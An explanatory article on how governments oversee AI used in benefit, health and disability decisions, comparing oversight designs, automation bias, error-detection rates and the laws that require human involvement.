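# Human oversight of government AI: the types in use and how to test whether they work

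## What human oversight of government AI means

Human oversight of government AI means that a public body assigns people to watch an AI system and step in when it is about to do harm. Public bodies use AI to flag suspicious benefit claims, summarise evidence for officials and, more recently, carry out sequences of office tasks. They usually defend these systems by pointing to a person who stays in charge. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, calls this the default answer in US policy, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive watching, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, citing decades of research on how people supervise automation in aviation, nuclear power and industry.

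### A refused advance

A person who claims Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for working-age people on low incomes, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) granted 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a machine-learning model, scores each request for fraud risk, and a high score sends the request to an official, who can decline it. The model's entry in the government's public register of algorithms states that "there is always a human intervention and decision".

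A claimant who reads only that sentence cannot tell what the official looked at, how much time the official had, whether the official was free to pay, or whether officials ever pay after the model flags a case. Other DWP publications answer some of these questions. The official reviews all available and relevant information and may approve or decline the request, but does not see the risk score and is not told that the model referred the case. DWP also refers some randomly chosen low-risk requests, so a referral does not necessarily mean the request was rated high-risk.

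There is much less information about how long officials spend on each case. DWP doesn't report this time, only a median delay of one day for claimants whom the model flags and an official then approves. It enters "N/A" under required training and withholds the number of cases.

Officials sometimes disagree with the flag and approve the request, and for some groups they do so often. The fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), gives no overall refusal rate, but it shows that officials refused flagged requests from couples 0.24 times as often as those from single claimants. Even if officials refused every flagged request from single claimants, they must have approved at least 76 per cent of those from couples. The published analysis does not show whether officials approve and refuse the right requests, because it counts a flag as correct when an official refuses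 the request and contains no separate check on the official's decision.

Outside bodies have sometimes seen information that the public cannot. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, visited DWP and discussed classified information about the model. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA accepted that the safeguards against bias were effective and explained that it could not publish the detail. It was concerned with discrimination by nationality and did not assess how well officials review cases.

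In both countries, a human legally makes the decision, but officials in Australia have had much less freedom to refuse an algorithm's result. An algorithm called the Integrated Assessment Tool sorts older people into funding levels for care at home. According to the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), an official with delegated legal power decides each person's level but must follow the methods that the rules prescribe. A Senate inquiry heard that human assessors cannot override the tool, and The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a senator asked what the assessors were there to do. The department later let assessors reopen and amend an assessment. Critics in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* called this a workaround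 because assessors still could not overrule the result.

### The working definition

In the summer of 2025, a group of computer scientists, psychologists, legal scholars and others met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to discuss human oversight. Gaube and colleagues published the resulting working definition, which describes human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It often runs across an organisation. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

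In this definition, "deliberate" means that somebody has appointed and trained the overseer, so a clerk who happens to notice a strange letter does not count. Several people can share the work. A caseworker might check single outputs while developers watch for trends over weeks. The Dagstuhl group separates such work into layers and treats monitoring as a problem of signal detection. The overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and acts once the evidence seems strong enough. This works only if the cues are available and the overseer notices them and reads them correctly. To intervene, the overseer might correct an output, stop a process or refer a case to a superior. Intervening requires authority, skill, willingness and an action that is practical at that moment.

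The questions about the refused advance fall under these conditions. What the official saw determines which cues were available, the time allowed affects whether the official could notice those cues, and the power to refuse concerns the official's authority.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of ambition for effective oversight. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is harder because the person has to recognise a bad output that the system presents as an ordinary one. Synergy is the hardest, because the person has to correct the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, well enough that the pair does better than either would separately. An agency that promises a human check on each case is promising at least error detection.

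### Functional and nominal oversight

Oversight is *functional* when there is evidence that the person overseeing the AI can change the outcome and does so when the AI is wrong. It is *nominal* when it is documented but there is no evidence that it works.

The distinction concerns evidence, so nominal oversight may prove to work well when tested. An agency that writes "a human decides" is often describing its workflow accurately, since somebody does open the file and press the button. But the agency may never have checked whether that person notices bad outputs, and it may repeat the assurance for a different system. When Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* covered disparities in DWP's fraud model in December 2024, the department replied that a caseworker always looks at all the available information. In November 2026 it was testing a different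 model, which picks existing claims for review, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* carried the same promise that staff make every decision. A new system needs its own evidence that oversight works, even if the old one had some.

The advances model partly meets this standard. Published figures show that officials can and do change the outcome, but not that they do so when the model is wrong.

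The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, makes a similar distinction. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as "meaningful" if the person's involvement improves decisions and is more than a formality, and "effective" if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes. Functional oversight is close to the EDPS's effective oversight, but also requires that someone can produce evidence of the effect.

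Definitions of "overseer" differ. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reserves the term for someone who can intervene but whose input is not required for every decision. On that view, a person who has to click "approve" each time, and does so without real judgement, is a step in the process rather than an overseer. Gaube and colleagues hold that one person can be both overseer and user. Their usage suits government better, because the caseworker who decides a claim is often the only person in a position to catch the system's mistake. The narrower view is still a useful warning that requiring someone to click "approve" does not show that they exercised judgement.

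### Three families of system

What a person has to oversee depends on what the system produces.

*Scoring and matching systems* rate a case, sort it into a class or link it to another record. The person overseeing the system reviews its flag or recommendation about one case, and usually sees only the cases that the system sends. For example, Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, has since January 2026 run a pilot called WISeR in six states, in which private companies use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires a human clinician to review every refusal but aims to approve requests automatically wherever possible. A clinician who sees only proposed refusals can overturn a wrong one, but will not catch a wrong approval.

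*Assistive systems* draft, summarise, transcribe or search for an official who remains the author of the result. The official has to check a text, and omissions are hard to catch because nothing in the text shows what is missing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses AI on its backlog of disability claims, most of which are waiting for evidence. According to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*, a VA official told Congress in July 2026 that a trained employee decides every claim. The senior Democrat on the subcommittee replied that the department had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, that its tools often produce incorrect information, and that it punishes staff who miss production targets. If that is right, employees still decide the claims but have less time to reread the files.

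*Agentic systems* carry out several steps toward a goal and act through other software. They may produce no single output to approve, so the person oversees permissions, logs and a sequence of actions. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called a human in the loop "untenable" because the staff are no longer there. He wanted agents to have minimal privileges on continuously monitored networks, as Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued at the same event for keeping people in the loop. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, and that such systems may need guardrails before deployment.

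### Automation bias and three rates

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong. The EDPS gives the example of 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms alongside AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience, so lack of expertise is only part of the explanation. The EDPS adds that agreeing with the system feels safer, because a person who overrides it and turns out to be mistaken has to answer for it. Habit matters too. Spatola found that people who had come to rely on a system that gave direct answers were later worse at spotting even obvious errors. DWP hides the score from its officials, which is a sensible defence because it prevents them from deferring to the score.

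Three rates describe how reviewers behave. The *override rate* is the share of all AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs they change or reject, and the *false override rate* is the share of correct outputs they change or reject.

Overrides are the easiest thing for agencies to count, but the count is easy to misread because good and poor reviewers can have the same override rate. For example, an office might receive 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong. Its reviewers change 60 outputs, of which 20 were wrong and 40 were right. They have caught 40 per cent of the errors (the detection rate) and wrongly changed about 4 per cent of the correct outputs (the false override rate). Reviewers in another office, given the same 1,000 outputs, also change 60, but 45 of those were wrong and 15 were right. They have caught 90 per cent of the errors and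 wrongly changed fewer than 2 per cent of the correct outputs. Both offices have an override rate of 6 per cent. Similarly, a very low override rate could mean that the system is excellent or that reviewers have stopped reading its outputs.

In the Medicare pilot in Texas, 62 per cent of requests were approved at first and 84 per cent after human review, Healthcare Dive reported. If the first figure reflects the software alone, reviewers overrode at least 22 per cent of all outputs and reversed more than half of the initial refusals. That is strong evidence that they could change the outcome. To calculate a detection rate, someone would have to judge the cases afresh and establish which initial refusals were wrong, including those the reviewers upheld.

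### Why government is different

Private companies also have people oversee AI, and their oversight has many of the same weaknesses. But a government decision, such as refusing a benefit or classifying a person's care needs, legally binds that person until the agency or a court changes it. The person also can't go elsewhere, the way an unhappy bank customer can try another bank. Universal Credit claimants, for example, have only one department to ask.

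The law also expects an official to answer for the decision and be able to give reasons for it. Software can interfere with those reasons even without AI. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes a tool that US disability examiners must use, which leads them through a set of screens and generates the explanation that judges later review. The Social Security Administration once changed the software so that examiners could no longer use a particular rule to direct a decision, without changing the regulation itself. A court that reads the resulting file has no reason to ask about an option that examiners were never shown.

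Answerability can weaken in other ways. In WISeR, the reviewing clinicians work for companies that earn a share of the savings from their reviews. Medicare audits those companies, penalises inaccurate decisions and withholds payment for refusals that patients overturn on appeal. EFF, a US digital rights group that sued for the programme's records, found that a company loses only 5 to 10 per cent of its payment for low quality scores, and that two companies had refused over 20,000 requests in three months. Gaube and colleagues warn of the opposite danger for individual officials: those who oversee a system without real control can become scapegoats for failures that designers or managers caused.

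### What each kind of evidence can show

Laws and policies set out what a government requires of its overseers, and often reveal what the drafters assumed a reviewer could do. Public registers show what agencies are willing to say about their own systems. Experiments give the clearest evidence of whether people catch errors, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong and can vary one condition at a time, but a volunteer in a study has no backlog and no manager. Operating records come from real officials with real caseloads and show how often they depart from the AI, though seldom whether they were right to. Auditors, inquiries and courts can obtain files that nobody else sees, but they tend to arrive after a complaint or a failure, so their findings explain how oversight failed in one place better than how often it fails in general. Studies of assistants and agents test how much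 of this evidence applies to systems that don't give the reviewer a single recommendation to accept or refuse.

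## Types of oversight and what each can do

A government office can truthfully say that a human oversees its AI whether an official signs every refusal before it goes out or an analyst reads a spreadsheet of last month's decisions. Both may be worth having, but only the official can help someone whose claim is still being decided.

### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux classify human oversight by whether a decision would still be made without the person. If it wouldn't, the person is a gate, which corresponds to a human "in the loop". If it would, but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is a switch, which corresponds to a human "on the loop".

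The test applies to a decision process as a whole. A person is a gate if the process can never produce an effective decision without them. A person is a switch if the process always produces a decision when nobody outside it intervenes, and the person can prevent, modify or override that decision. If software has computed a refusal but the letter can't go out until an official signs it, the refusal is not yet effective, so the official is a gate, however routine the signature.

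Older scales of automation rank systems by how much authority the machine has, not by what happens when the person does nothing. On the scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. If the person does nothing, a level 5 system waits, while a level 6 system goes ahead. A short-staffed benefits office with a gate will build up a backlog, which managers can see. With a veto window, the same office will send out unchecked decisions with no visible sign of a problem.

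It is also hard to tell when an overseer who can stop a system's output is doing the job well. When the overseer examines a decision and rightly leaves it alone, the outcome is the same as if the overseer had not checked it. Baum and Laux still regard this watchfulness as a large part of oversight, because the overseer would have stopped the output if it had been bad. An agency therefore needs more than a record of outcomes to show that its overseers are watchful.

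A person can intervene in an AI system's decisions at three points. In *live monitoring*, the person watches the system run and can step in before a decision takes effect. In *later review*, the person reads logs or samples and changes how the system will behave in future. With *advance limits*, the person sets what the system may do before it runs. Only live monitoring can correct a decision the system is currently making. Advance limits are judged by whether the system's range of possible decisions is narrow enough, rather than by whether a particular decision was acceptable. They are part of the system's design, not a form of oversight, unless they apply to a live process in a particular setting and somebody can revise them after seeing how the system behaves.

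The length of the delay doesn't affect this classification. If an office holds back a week's decisions until a reviewer has read them, Baum and Laux group this with live monitoring because the reviewer can still stop each decision.

The paper's other dimension is how the person thinks, tested by whether they could have reached the same judgement without the machine. A judge who weighs a reoffending score alongside the case file could have done so, and the paper calls this relationship with the machine complementary. A hospital clinician who has worked with a warning system for years may have come to assess danger the way the system does, and will do so even when deciding to override it. The paper calls this relationship hybrid. Both kinds occur at gates and at switches, and there are many degrees in between. The worry for oversight is that a checker whose judgement is hybrid will tend to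 miss what the system misses.

None of this shows that the person does anything useful. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor the system and intervene so as to substantially reduce its risks. An official who approves everything unread is a gate but doesn't meet this definition. The paper doesn't specify how large a reduction counts as "substantial", because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

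### Seven designs

At the Dagstuhl seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed the forms that human involvement can take. People can approve outputs, monitor the system and intervene, keep the AI in a supporting role, correct or stop it, or re-examine a contested output. They may check every output or only a sample, and may do so always or only on request (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, *Challenges of Human Oversight*). Dividing this list by which cases a person sees, and when, gives seven designs.

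| Design | Who acts, and when | What they can change | Government example | How it becomes nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every case | An official, before any decision takes effect | That decision | Hurricane Score, US Department of Homeland Security | Officials sign without reading, or may not disagree |
| Review of referred or adverse cases | A reviewer, before a flagged or unfavourable decision takes effect | That decision | Medicare's WISeR pilot | The errors lie in cases that nobody refers |
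| Live monitoring | An operator, while the system runs | Decisions not yet in effect, or the whole system | US Navy ship navigation | The operator can't tell that something is wrong |
| Later review | An auditor or analyst, after decisions take effect | Future decisions | Audit of Michigan's fraud findings | Nobody acts on the findings |
| Advance limits | Managers, before the system runs | The range of things the system may do | Fingerprint quality thresholds, Homeland Security | Nobody revisits the limits |
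| Review on complaint or appeal | A reviewer, after the person affected objects | That decision, usually after some harm | Medicare appeals | People don't know they can object, or can't |
| Checking an assistant's draft | The official who will use the text | The text and what follows from it | Complaint summaries, US Department of Justice | The official reads the draft and never the source |

*Approval of every case* gives a person the chance to catch every error before it takes effect. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) examines three years of entries that US agencies filed about their AI. One entry covers Homeland Security's Hurricane Score, which staff use when they review individual cases. The department promises "individualized assessments" but concedes that an inaccurate score might lead to requirements that are too strict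 or too lenient, so it expects the score to sometimes sway the person who is supposed to check it. Approving every case also takes the most staff time of any type of oversight, so it tends to weaken when caseloads grow. It can be nominal from the start if officials must sign but may not disagree, as critics said of Australia's home-care assessments.

*Review of referred or adverse cases* saves much of that time, but the referral rule determines which kinds of mistake a person can catch. WISeR's clinicians, for example, see only proposed refusals, so they can't catch mistaken approvals. Even careful, well-trained reviewers may miss most of a system's errors if those errors are never referred to them. Reviewers' motives also matter. The Dagstuhl group lists "fitting intentions" among the conditions for effective oversight, but WISeR's reviewers work for companies that gain from refusals.

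*Live monitoring* suits machines that must act too quickly for a person to approve each action. The clearest government example is military and involves ordinary navigation software. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) recounts how the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode, without knowing that this removed safeguards and let the crew transfer steering between stations without realising it. The screen showed which station was in control, but the type was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong one was steering. The crew were watching and had the authority to act, but they didn't know what state the system was in.

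*Later review* can find patterns that are invisible in a single case, but it changes nothing unless someone acts on it. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. If they didn't answer an automated questionnaire, it began to take their tax refunds and wages, with no official involved at any point. An audit later found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the accusation, 44 per cent were still wrong. Reviewers therefore missed many errors, though the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how much they helped, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding. By then it had taken people's money, and it eventually reversed about 44,000 cases and refunded $21 million.

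Homeland Security's Biometrics Enrollment Tool, which Das and colleagues also describe, is an example of *advance limits*. It compares each fingerprint's quality score with thresholds that match FBI specifications. People exercised their judgement when they chose the thresholds, before the tool was used. Advance limits work at any speed and volume, so they appeal to agencies that are planning to use AI agents. But the people who set the limits have to foresee what could go wrong, and the limits become outdated if nobody compares them with results.

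With *review on complaint or appeal*, the person affected has to find the error. Claimants know their own circumstances, so they can notice errors that officials would miss. But they need to learn that a decision exists, understand it and have the energy to contest it. MiDAS sent its questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, so their right to reply did little to protect them. Appeals have more force in Medicare's WISeR program, where companies lose their payment for a refusal that a patient overturns.

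The last type is *checking an assistant's draft*. The Justice Department writes in one entry that "with limited staff, we use AI to summarize incoming public complaints". This is a gate under the causal test, because nothing happens to a complaint until an official acts. But the official forms a view of the complaint from the AI's summary, and might correct the wording of every summary without noticing what it leaves out. An office that adopts the tool because it is short of staff may also have too few people to check the summaries.

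### One claim through all seven

Suppose a man claims a disability benefit. Page 41 of his 80-page file is a scanned letter from a consultant confirming that he can't work. The AI misses the letter and flags his claim for refusal.

Suppose an AI refuses a man's claim because it missed a letter in his file showing that he should be paid. If an official has to approve every case or review every refusal, the official can open the file, find the letter and pay him. If officials review only the claims that the AI marks as uncertain, and the AI is confidently wrong about this one, the refusal goes out without review. If the AI writes a summary of the file for an official to check, the summary won't mention the letter, and the official may refuse him in good faith.

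An operator monitoring the system live would see one refusal among hundreds, with nothing to distinguish it. The operator might notice a sudden jump in refusals and halt the system, but that would help the man only if his refusal hadn't yet taken effect.

Suppose the refusal does go out. He appeals, encloses the letter and wins some months later, after living without the money in the meantime. His appeal doesn't change the AI, so it will treat the next claimant with a scanned letter the same way. Then an analyst sampling last quarter's refusals discovers that the software skips scanned pages, and managers stop using it to rate any file that contains them. This helps everyone who claims from then on. The same rule would have helped him if managers had introduced it earlier, but later review does nothing for him or others already refused unless the office reopens their claims.

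### How sorting shapes results before anyone decides

All of this happens after a claim has reached the front of the queue, but the US Social Security Administration also uses models to choose which claims get there first. According to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), the agency processes millions of disability claims a year through a complex series of steps, so software can influence a claim at many points before the final decision.

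One of these models, Quick Disability Determinations, has been in use for two decades. According to a Social Security Administration page, the agency introduced it in six north-eastern states in August 2006 and extended it nationally between October 2007 and March 2008. It screens new applications for cases where approval is highly likely and medical evidence is readily available, so that staff can decide them quickly. Its scores are based on past application forms from millions of people, according to the agency's AI inventory (Social Security Administration, 2024). The inventory also lists a model that refers cases to judges or senior staff for priority review.

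Two applicants may be equally ill, but one's hospital sends its records the same day while the other's doctor takes weeks. The model selects claims whose evidence is easy to get, so the first applicant is more likely to receive a quick decision. An official may eventually decide both claims correctly, but nobody decides that the second applicant should wait. A claim the model doesn't select stays in the ordinary queue, with no output for an official to approve or reject.

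Two more models, Pre-Effectuation Review and Targeted Denial Review, later select claims with a "high likelihood of error" for further review. An applicant whose wrongly decided claim gets a low score does not get this review and has to rely on an appeal. Checking only the selected claims also can't show how many errors the models missed. To estimate that, the agency would need to review some unselected claims at random, much as the UK's Department for Work and Pensions refers some low-risk requests for advances.

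Das and colleagues conclude that such sorting "shapes outcomes before any person reviews the case". Under the causal test, the official is a gate only on whether to pay. The model acts by default on how soon to decide and how closely to look, and only the people who set its limits or study its results afterwards can correct it. The statement that "a human makes every decision" is true of the payment but leaves out the timing and level of scrutiny.

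A claim may also pass through assistive tools. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes plans to improve the agency's Intelligent Medical-Language Analysis Generation tool, as medical records grow more complex and staff remain scarce. One claim could therefore involve a sorting model, a reading tool, an official and an error-finding model, each of which needs a different kind of check.

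### Layers

No single overseer could do all that checking. Gaube and colleagues divide it among at least three layers. People in the *real-time* layer stop or correct individual outputs before they do harm. People in the *systemic* layer look at many outputs together and retrain the system, redesign it or change the work around it. People in the *compliance* layer enforce the law and any contracts. In a benefits office, the overseers might be a caseworker, an analyst who compares refusal rates between groups, and an auditor who can require the supplier to fix the model.

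Different types of oversight catch different problems. A caseworker can find a letter on page 41 of a claimant's file, but can't tell from a day's files that the model treats single people more harshly than couples. An analyst comparing outcomes across many claims can see that difference, but won't read the letter. An agency that describes only its caseworkers therefore hasn't explained how it would discover a bias that shows up only across thousands of claims.

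Information also has to travel between the layers. A caseworker who keeps correcting the same mistake needs a way to report it to somebody who can change the model, or the mistake will keep reaching other caseworkers. Adding overseers can also make oversight worse. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them.

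### Control, oversight and what agencies actually build

Some researchers would not call all seven designs oversight. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that regulators have conflated control with oversight. They define *control* as operational work, done before or during use, that prevents failures. *Oversight* happens afterwards or at the level of policy, and it detects failures, repairs them or gives people reasons to avoid them. On this view, approval gates, live monitoring and advance limits are mostly control, while later review and appeals are oversight.

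This vocabulary clashes with that of Baum and Laux, for whom an overseer is somebody who can step in while the system runs, and with ordinary usage, in which "human oversight" covers everything. The distinction is still useful for reading a government's promises. If an agency's only safeguard is a right of appeal, it has promised to repair mistakes but not to prevent them. Manheim and Homewood add that oversight can prevent failures only if it leads to some form of control. An audit team that finds a fault but can't alter the model, its thresholds or the workflow has to persuade someone else to fix it.

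Control is limited because someone must either define in advance what the system may do or judge its actions as they happen. Defining this in advance is feasible for a narrow task, such as checking a fingerprint's quality, but much harder when circumstances keep changing. Judging actions as they happen requires a person who can keep up with the system.

Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, approached the subject from the other direction, by asking practitioners what they had built. They sent more than 80 invitations, interviewed people about 20 AI systems in use, and drew each workflow together with the person who knew it. They expected three types and ended up with four:

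- *autonomous* (four systems), where the AI's output is final;
- *conditionally autonomous* (four), where the output is final unless some check sends it to a person;
- *human-approved* (five), where a person must accept the output;
- *human-led with AI assistance* (seven), where a person may use the output in a larger piece of work.

Live monitoring is missing from this list. This doesn't show that it is rare, because the sample had only 20 systems, recruited largely through the researchers' contacts. But it is consistent with the idea that offices that handle files can usually hold a case until a person reviews it, or let it through and review it later.

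The workflows also show how one process can combine several types of oversight. In one insurance system, the AI may deny a claim by itself if the claim is simple and the AI's confidence is above a set threshold (an advance limit). An analyst decides the other claims (review of referred cases), and any customer can appeal (review on complaint). This is nearly the reverse of WISeR, where the software may approve alone but may not refuse. Both systems are "conditionally autonomous" in Fabric's terms, but a customer wrongly refused by the insurer's AI can only appeal.

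Fabric's five levels of institutional oversight range from ad hoc practice to legal regulation, the strictest. All four autonomous systems operated under legal regulation, so an organisation can have strict rules for a system but nobody who can change its final output. Jorgensen and colleagues say their repository can't show whether any of these arrangements work.

### What else the person is for

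The types of oversight described so far rely on a person to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons a lawmaker might want a human in the loop, only some of which concern accuracy. The person may correct the system, take over in an emergency, give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, take responsibility, serve as proof that somebody did something, slow things down, keep a job, or help people deal with the system. Policymakers rarely say which of these they have in mind, and nobody can judge whether the person is succeeding without knowing that.

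Correction involves several tasks, because an output may be factually wrong, right in general but wrong for a particular person, or accurate on the data but still unfair. For example, a medical risk model might reasonably assume that blood transfusions are available, and a doctor would have to adjust its estimate for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. Officials can make such adjustments only if they have some freedom to depart from the result, but too much freedom loses the consistency that was a reason to use the software.

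The argument from dignity has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, it is disrespectful for a machine to make an important decision about someone, and having a human decide is enough to remove the disrespect. In the weak form, a human decision-maker matters because they can listen, take account of unusual circumstances and let the claimant argue back. If the strong form is right, an official who never catches an error may still be doing something worthwhile, but that is hard to believe when the official never meets the claimant and looks at the file for a few seconds. The weak form is more plausible. It is also easier to test, because it requires that what the claimant says can change the result.

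An official can fairly be held accountable for a decision only if they had the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Without those, the official becomes what Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents in highly automated systems and the press coverage that followed, and described how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over the machine. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone because the nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone takes the impact of a crash and protects the driver.

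After the destroyer collision, the Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its other destroyers. Crootof and colleagues report that nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system was known to have faced consequences. When an agency blames the operator, it has less reason to fix the design, so the next operator faces the same problem.

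Involving a human can also make a bad system easier to defend. Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman found that people regard a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI is involved in it, so an agency can gain legitimacy by pointing to a human's involvement even if that person doesn't improve the decision. Ben Green argues that requirements for human oversight often legitimise faulty government algorithms without fixing them. This is a reason to ask for evidence that oversight works, but it doesn't show that oversight is useless.

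### Hard cases

**Caseworkers as overseers.** A caseworker is often both a gate and the AI's only overseer. Baum and Laux accept this arrangement but see a conflict in it, because someone who has to keep cases moving is part of the process and will find it hard to keep a critical distance from it. They suggest two remedies, though neither removes the conflict entirely. The agency can put an independent overseer in another layer, or it can design the software to show caseworkers when their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

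A person's role in oversight can depend on where the AI system is said to end, and people can dispute that boundary. Manheim and Homewood imagine an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. Managers can accurately describe this as an automated system overseen by a separate inspector, or as one system that includes a human. Similarly, an agency can say that its AI process ends with a recommendation, so no person is needed for it to run, or that the process ends with the letter to the claimant, which makes the caseworker a gate.

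For the claimant, it makes sense to draw the boundary where something changes in their life. Doing so also exposes checks that stop too early. In one of the Fabric systems, an AI turns a video of an older person's exercises into an animated skeleton, and a physiotherapist checks that the animation is good enough. A second model then uses the animation to produce a risk report, the part that matters most, which goes to the user without anyone reviewing it.

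**Review before a decision takes effect.** Social Security's Pre-Effectuation Review takes place after an official has decided a claim but before the decision takes effect. Like later review, it rechecks finished work, but the reviewer can still change the result for that applicant. For the claims it selects, it therefore belongs with the designs that can stop an error.

**Users as overseers.** One local government in the Fabric repository runs a chatbot that helps residents find information on its website. Jorgensen and colleagues class it as human-led, their highest level of human oversight, because the resident decides what to do with each answer. But the resident asking the question may be the person least able to tell that the answer is wrong. Nobody has appointed or trained residents to oversee the chatbot, so they aren't overseers under the Dagstuhl definition. The local government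 built the chatbot for less risky topics, which works much like an advance limit.

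## What laws and policies require, and what they assume

Most laws on government AI require only a few of the types of oversight described above. Usually a person must make or approve the decision, or review it if the claimant asks. Lawmakers have written much less about how an agency should prove that this person catches errors.

A rule can require four things of an overseer. *Presence* means that a person takes part, *power* that they can change the result, *competence* that they have the skill and training to judge it, and *effectiveness* that their involvement makes harm less likely. A signature is enough to prove presence, and a training record is partial evidence of competence. To prove effectiveness, an agency needs to know how many outputs were wrong and how many of those the overseer caught.

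### Green's survey of 41 policies

The best-known study of these rules is Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, read academic and news coverage of AI regulation, and collected documents about two controversial kinds of risk-scoring tool in the US. One kind predicts reoffending, and the other, used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, helps child welfare staff decide which families to investigate. Green kept every document that discussed how people should use or oversee an algorithm, which left 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about the two kinds of tool. Green sorted these by the principle each emphasised.

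Twenty of the 41 policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, and all twenty are laws or bills. Some, such as Kenya's and South Africa's, prohibit these decisions by default, while Brazil's and Uganda's allow them but give the people affected protections. Twelve give people the right to ask a human to reconsider the decision.

Fourteen documents stress human discretion, including all ten about the risk-scoring tools. Those ten present discretion as the remedy for a tool's mistakes. Allegheny County, for instance, wrote that its supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions".

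The remaining seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None defines the word precisely, but Green found three recurring ideas: the person must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh other information instead of depending on the algorithm.

These counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide, because Green looked for prominent policies and a quarter of the documents concern tools chosen for being controversial. The survey also covers only human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, so its criticisms don't necessarily apply to later review or to limits set in advance. The survey does show what drafters had in mind, and Green found no policy that required an agency to test people and the algorithm together before using the algorithm.

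### From "solely" to "meaningful"

The model for the first group is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that another law authorises. Read literally, the article requires only that a person be present, since a decision is no longer *solely* automated if one official clicks "approve". European privacy regulators tried to close this gap with guidance, quoted by Green, that requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" and the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

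The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, two organisations could avoid Article 22 by having one calculate the score and the other formally approve the result.

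This matters for government because one body often scores a case that another decides. The ruling also makes it legally relevant how people use a score in practice, because it relied on a finding by the German court that referred the case that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. An agency in the same position would therefore have to check how often its officials depart from a score, as well as whether its manual allows them to. But frequent disagreement wouldn't show that officials were disagreeing in the right cases.

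The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put the word "meaningful" into UK statute. Under its replacement for the UK's version of Article 22, which took effect in February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, but the Act itself sets no measure.

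The new law also relaxed the old restrictions by letting organisations make most of their significant decisions automatically, unless the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. So the main effect of calling a person's involvement meaningful is that these safeguards do not apply.

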